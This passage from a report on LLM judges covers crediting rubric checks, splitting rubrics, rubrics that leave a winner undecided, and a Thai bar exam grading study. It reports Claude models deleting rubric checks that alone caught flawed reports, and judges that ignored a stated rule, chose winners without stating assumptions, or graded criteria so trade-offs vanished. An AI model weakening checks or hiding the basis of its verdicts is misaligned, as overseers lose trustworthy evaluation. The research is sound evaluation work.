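| S (steps) | 11 | 6 × ½ = 3 | 5 | 5 correct answers pass |

A rationale summary would rank S slightly above P. But S causes all the wrongly failed answers, and removing it would let no flawed answers through, because P also catches the six that S catches. Removing P would let four through. Counting mentions cannot show this, because a mention counts the same whether the check decided the verdict or repeated another check's result. The values hold only for removing one check at a time, and removing both would let all ten flawed answers pass.

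The researchers recalculated the verdicts for each smaller rubric from the stored yes/no answers instead of grading the texts again. This assumes that a judge's answer to one check doesn't depend on which other checks are on the list. When they tested the assumption with lists of different lengths, 2.1% to 3.5% of the answers changed, compared with up to 3.2% when they reran the same list.

They then used the values to study what happens when a model revises its own or someone else's rubric. Over four rounds, Claude models reviewed the checks for ambiguity and gaps, without seeing which reports were correct. In the worst case, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%. Across 12 series of revisions, the models deleted 186 checks, and 78 of these had each been the only check to catch a particular flawed report. Only 2 of the 186 had any blame for failing a correct report.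 Claude Opus often deleted a check on whether the report mentioned every other real weakness, and once called it vague. In those two series, the share of unanticipated omissions that the rubric caught fell from 100% to 25% and 8%.

Credit and blame require a reference label for each text. A check gets no credit if the labelled sample contains no example of the flaw it guards against. The arithmetic works only if a text must pass every check, so a weighted rubric needs a different calculation. All the judges and revisers were Claude models.

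Shapley values also don't explain the judge's individual answers. An auditor would still need a swap test to find out whether a label caused the judge's "no" to S.

### Does splitting a rubric improve the grades?

Separate checks make verdicts easier to trace, but they can also make them less accurate. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) found this in most of their tests in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND.

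In the simplest method, the judge received the whole rubric in one prompt and returned a score. In criteria decomposition, a model first split the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and an optimiser set their weights using machine-written examples. The researchers tried both methods on school essays and on chatbots' responses to harmful requests. The figures below are the average difference from the human graders' score as a share of the scale, so lower is better:

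| Judge | Essays: whole rubric | Essays: split rubric | Harmful requests: whole rubric | Harmful requests: split rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.133 | 0.387 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.098 | 0.235 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128 | 0.142 | 0.114 | 0.218 |
| GPT-4o | 0.119 | 0.155 | 0.105 | 0.196 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 | 0.167 | 0.146 | 0.251 |

The split rubric had a larger error in all ten comparisons, though the difference was negligible for GPT-4.1 on essays. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of splitting, because the weights came from artificial examples and Dev and colleagues suspect those weights didn't suit the real texts. For the harmful requests, the reference score was the number of yes votes from three people. If most responses got zero or three, a weighted average of many subcriteria would often be too near the middle.

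A second kind of splitting, in which the judge checked each required item in a separate call and the program added up the points, had mixed results. On biology questions with up to 22 required items, it reduced the error of Claude 3.5 Haiku from 0.263 to 0.155 and helped the two mini models, but made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o slightly worse. On records of AI agents trying to order DNA sequences, it made all five models worse.

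The headline reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, which the report attributes to the single rubric, comes from the choice of model, because the weaker models in the comparison also used a single rubric. It should not count as evidence against splitting the rubric. The researchers also used old judges and left out reasoning models, so current judges may cope better with a split rubric, or may gain even less from it.

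These results suggest that splitting a rubric to make rationales easier to count could produce a tidier summary but less accurate verdicts. Similarly, the structured rubric in *DramaGrow* made rationales more convincing without making verdicts more accurate.

### Rubrics that do not determine a winner

A rubric that requires a text to pass every check at least specifies how to combine the results, but many rubrics only list criteria. Suppose a judge compares two answers about cleaning a filter on safety and concision. Answer A includes the power warning but is too long, while answer B is short but omits the warning. Each passes only one criterion, so the list alone doesn't determine which is better.

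If safety has weight w and concision has weight 1 − w, A scores w and B scores 1 − w, so

A's lead over B = w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1

A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 when w = 0.7, and B wins by the same margin when w = 0.3. The rubric gives no weights, so it supports neither verdict. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, call such a rubric underdetermined. They count a verdict as supported only if the same text wins under every weighting the rubric permits. If the rubric required a safety weight of at least 0.6, A would lead by at least 0.2 and the rubric would support a verdict for A.

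The researchers tested whether judges recognise such cases. They created pairs of answers to simple tasks, such as addition and unit conversion, with five pass/fail criteria. In the main test, the judges received the correct result for each criterion ("only A passes", "only B passes" or "same") instead of the answers themselves. Under the prompt's explicit rule, they could choose a winner only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The prompt banned weights and majority voting. If each answer was better on at least one criterion, the judge had to reply "underdetermined".

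Six open models, with reasoning switched off where they had that option, correctly handled all 2,855 pairs that had no conflict. On the 1,345 pairs with a conflict, they still chose a winner in 9% to 81% of cases, depending on the model, giving 2,233 unsupported verdicts in total. The researchers then swapped the labels A and B. In 577 cases a model picked the same underlying answer both times, and it was always the one that won on more criteria. The models were applying the majority rule that the prompt had banned. Most of the other verdicts depended on the order.

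The prompt specified what to do in a conflict, so this test measures whether judges obey a stated rule. Reasoning largely stops them from breaking it. In a separate test, three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule twice in 9,720 judgements.

Reasoning can't supply a weighting that the rubric's author never chose. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol, a recent reasoning model, 200 pairs of full answers with conflicts, each in both orders. With the explicit rule it never chose a winner. Without any rule about trade-offs, it chose one in 176 of 400 cases, and 119 of those 176 responses did not state the assumption that made the verdict possible. (The output format changed along with the rule, so the rule may not account for the whole difference.)

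Key points would not reveal the missing assumption either. Suppose one answer in each of 100 pairs is safer and the other is more concise. One judge always picks the safer answer, and another always picks the more concise one. If both write balanced rationales, both summaries will contain "One answer is safer" (100%) and "One answer is more concise" (100%), although the judges disagree on every pair.

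If the rationales mention only the winner's strengths, the first judge's summary will list "Safer" for all 100 pairs. This shows which criterion won, but any weight on safety above 0.5 would have produced the same verdicts. The count is even less informative in a normal run, because it includes pairs in which the safer answer was just as concise and there was no trade-off. An auditor should count which criterion wins in only the pairs where the two conflict. To estimate how much the judge values safety, she could lengthen the safer answer by 20, 50 and 100 words and see when the verdict changes.

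A judge can also avoid the trade-off by grading the criteria so that they don't conflict. In another test, four human raters had agreed that each of 23 pairs involved a conflict between helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Four reasoning judges applied the explicit rule to these pairs, again in both orders. GPT-6.1-sol still picked a winner in 16 of 45 valid responses, and Qwen3.8-27B in 35 of 46. Whenever these two judges picked a winner, their own criterion results contained no conflict, so the verdict followed the rule. A summary of such rationales would not show that a trade-off existed.

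Rubric writers can settle many conflicts between criteria by setting a range for each weight, without choosing exact values. Suppose there are four criteria and each weight must be between 0.20 and 0.40. A text that wins on three criteria and loses on one then always wins overall, because the three weights add up to at least 0.60 and the fourth is at most 0.40. When Pan and colleagues applied these limits to 30,425 human comparisons of chatbots, the share with a supported winner rose from 78.0% to 80.5%. The newly settled verdicts differed from the person's overall choice in 3.9% of cases, compared with 0.9% for pairs without a conflict. Stating the trade-off lets readers trace how a verdict was reached, but they may still disagree with it.

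### One regulation, two readings

Even a rubric with official score levels can leave a decision open. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners and 26 LLM judges graded the same 15 Thai bar exam-style answers. All the graders had the question, a model answer and the official grading regulation.

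The regulation combines two things: whether the conclusion is correct and how good the reasoning is. A correct conclusion with unusable reasoning gets 0 to 1 point out of 10, while one with good reasoning gets 7 to 8. In three answers, the candidate reached the correct conclusion about a company director's authority but did not name Section 1023/1, the decisive provision. The regulation doesn't specify how serious such an omission is. These are the scores for the three answers:

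| Grader | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Examiner B | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Examiner C | 8 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 5.5 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |

Examiner A treated the missing section number as fatal. B and C gave credit because the candidate had explained the principle, even without citing the section. The three LLM judges in the table named the missing section in all nine of their justifications, so they identified the same omission as the examiners. A rationale summary could therefore list the same key point, "Does not cite Section 1023/1", for a grader who gives 1 and one who gives 8.

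The disagreement on these three answers made the examiners' overall agreement much lower. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.36 on all 15 answers and 0.73 without these three. The three LLM judges scored 0.77 on all 15 answers and 0.79 without them. An auditor who saw only the figures for all 15 answers might conclude that the LLM judges were much more reliable than the examiners.

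Akarajaradwong and colleagues classify 22 of the 26 LLM judges as close to B and C's reading because they averaged at least 5 on the three answers. Only 16 averaged within B and C's range of 6 to 8. Several others, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, took a middle position, with reasoning they called acceptable. No LLM judge consistently graded as A did. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest, scoring two of the answers 1 and 0.5 and the third 5.5.

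The evidence comes from three answers with the same omission, and a panel of three examiners is too small to establish which reading is more common in the profession. Even if Thai examiners were evenly split, half of all such panels would have a lenient majority. The study still shows how an auditor could mistake a gap in the rubric for an error by the judge. Nearly every LLM judge would appear far too lenient on these answers if A's grades were the reference labels, but most would appear roughly right if B's were used instead.

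Choosing the judge that best matches the examiners' average would favour the majority's reading without anyone deciding that it is correct. Before counting such disagreements as errors, the auditor should ask the people responsible for the regulation how to treat a missing citation, add their decision to the rubric, and have the examiners and the judges regrade the answers.
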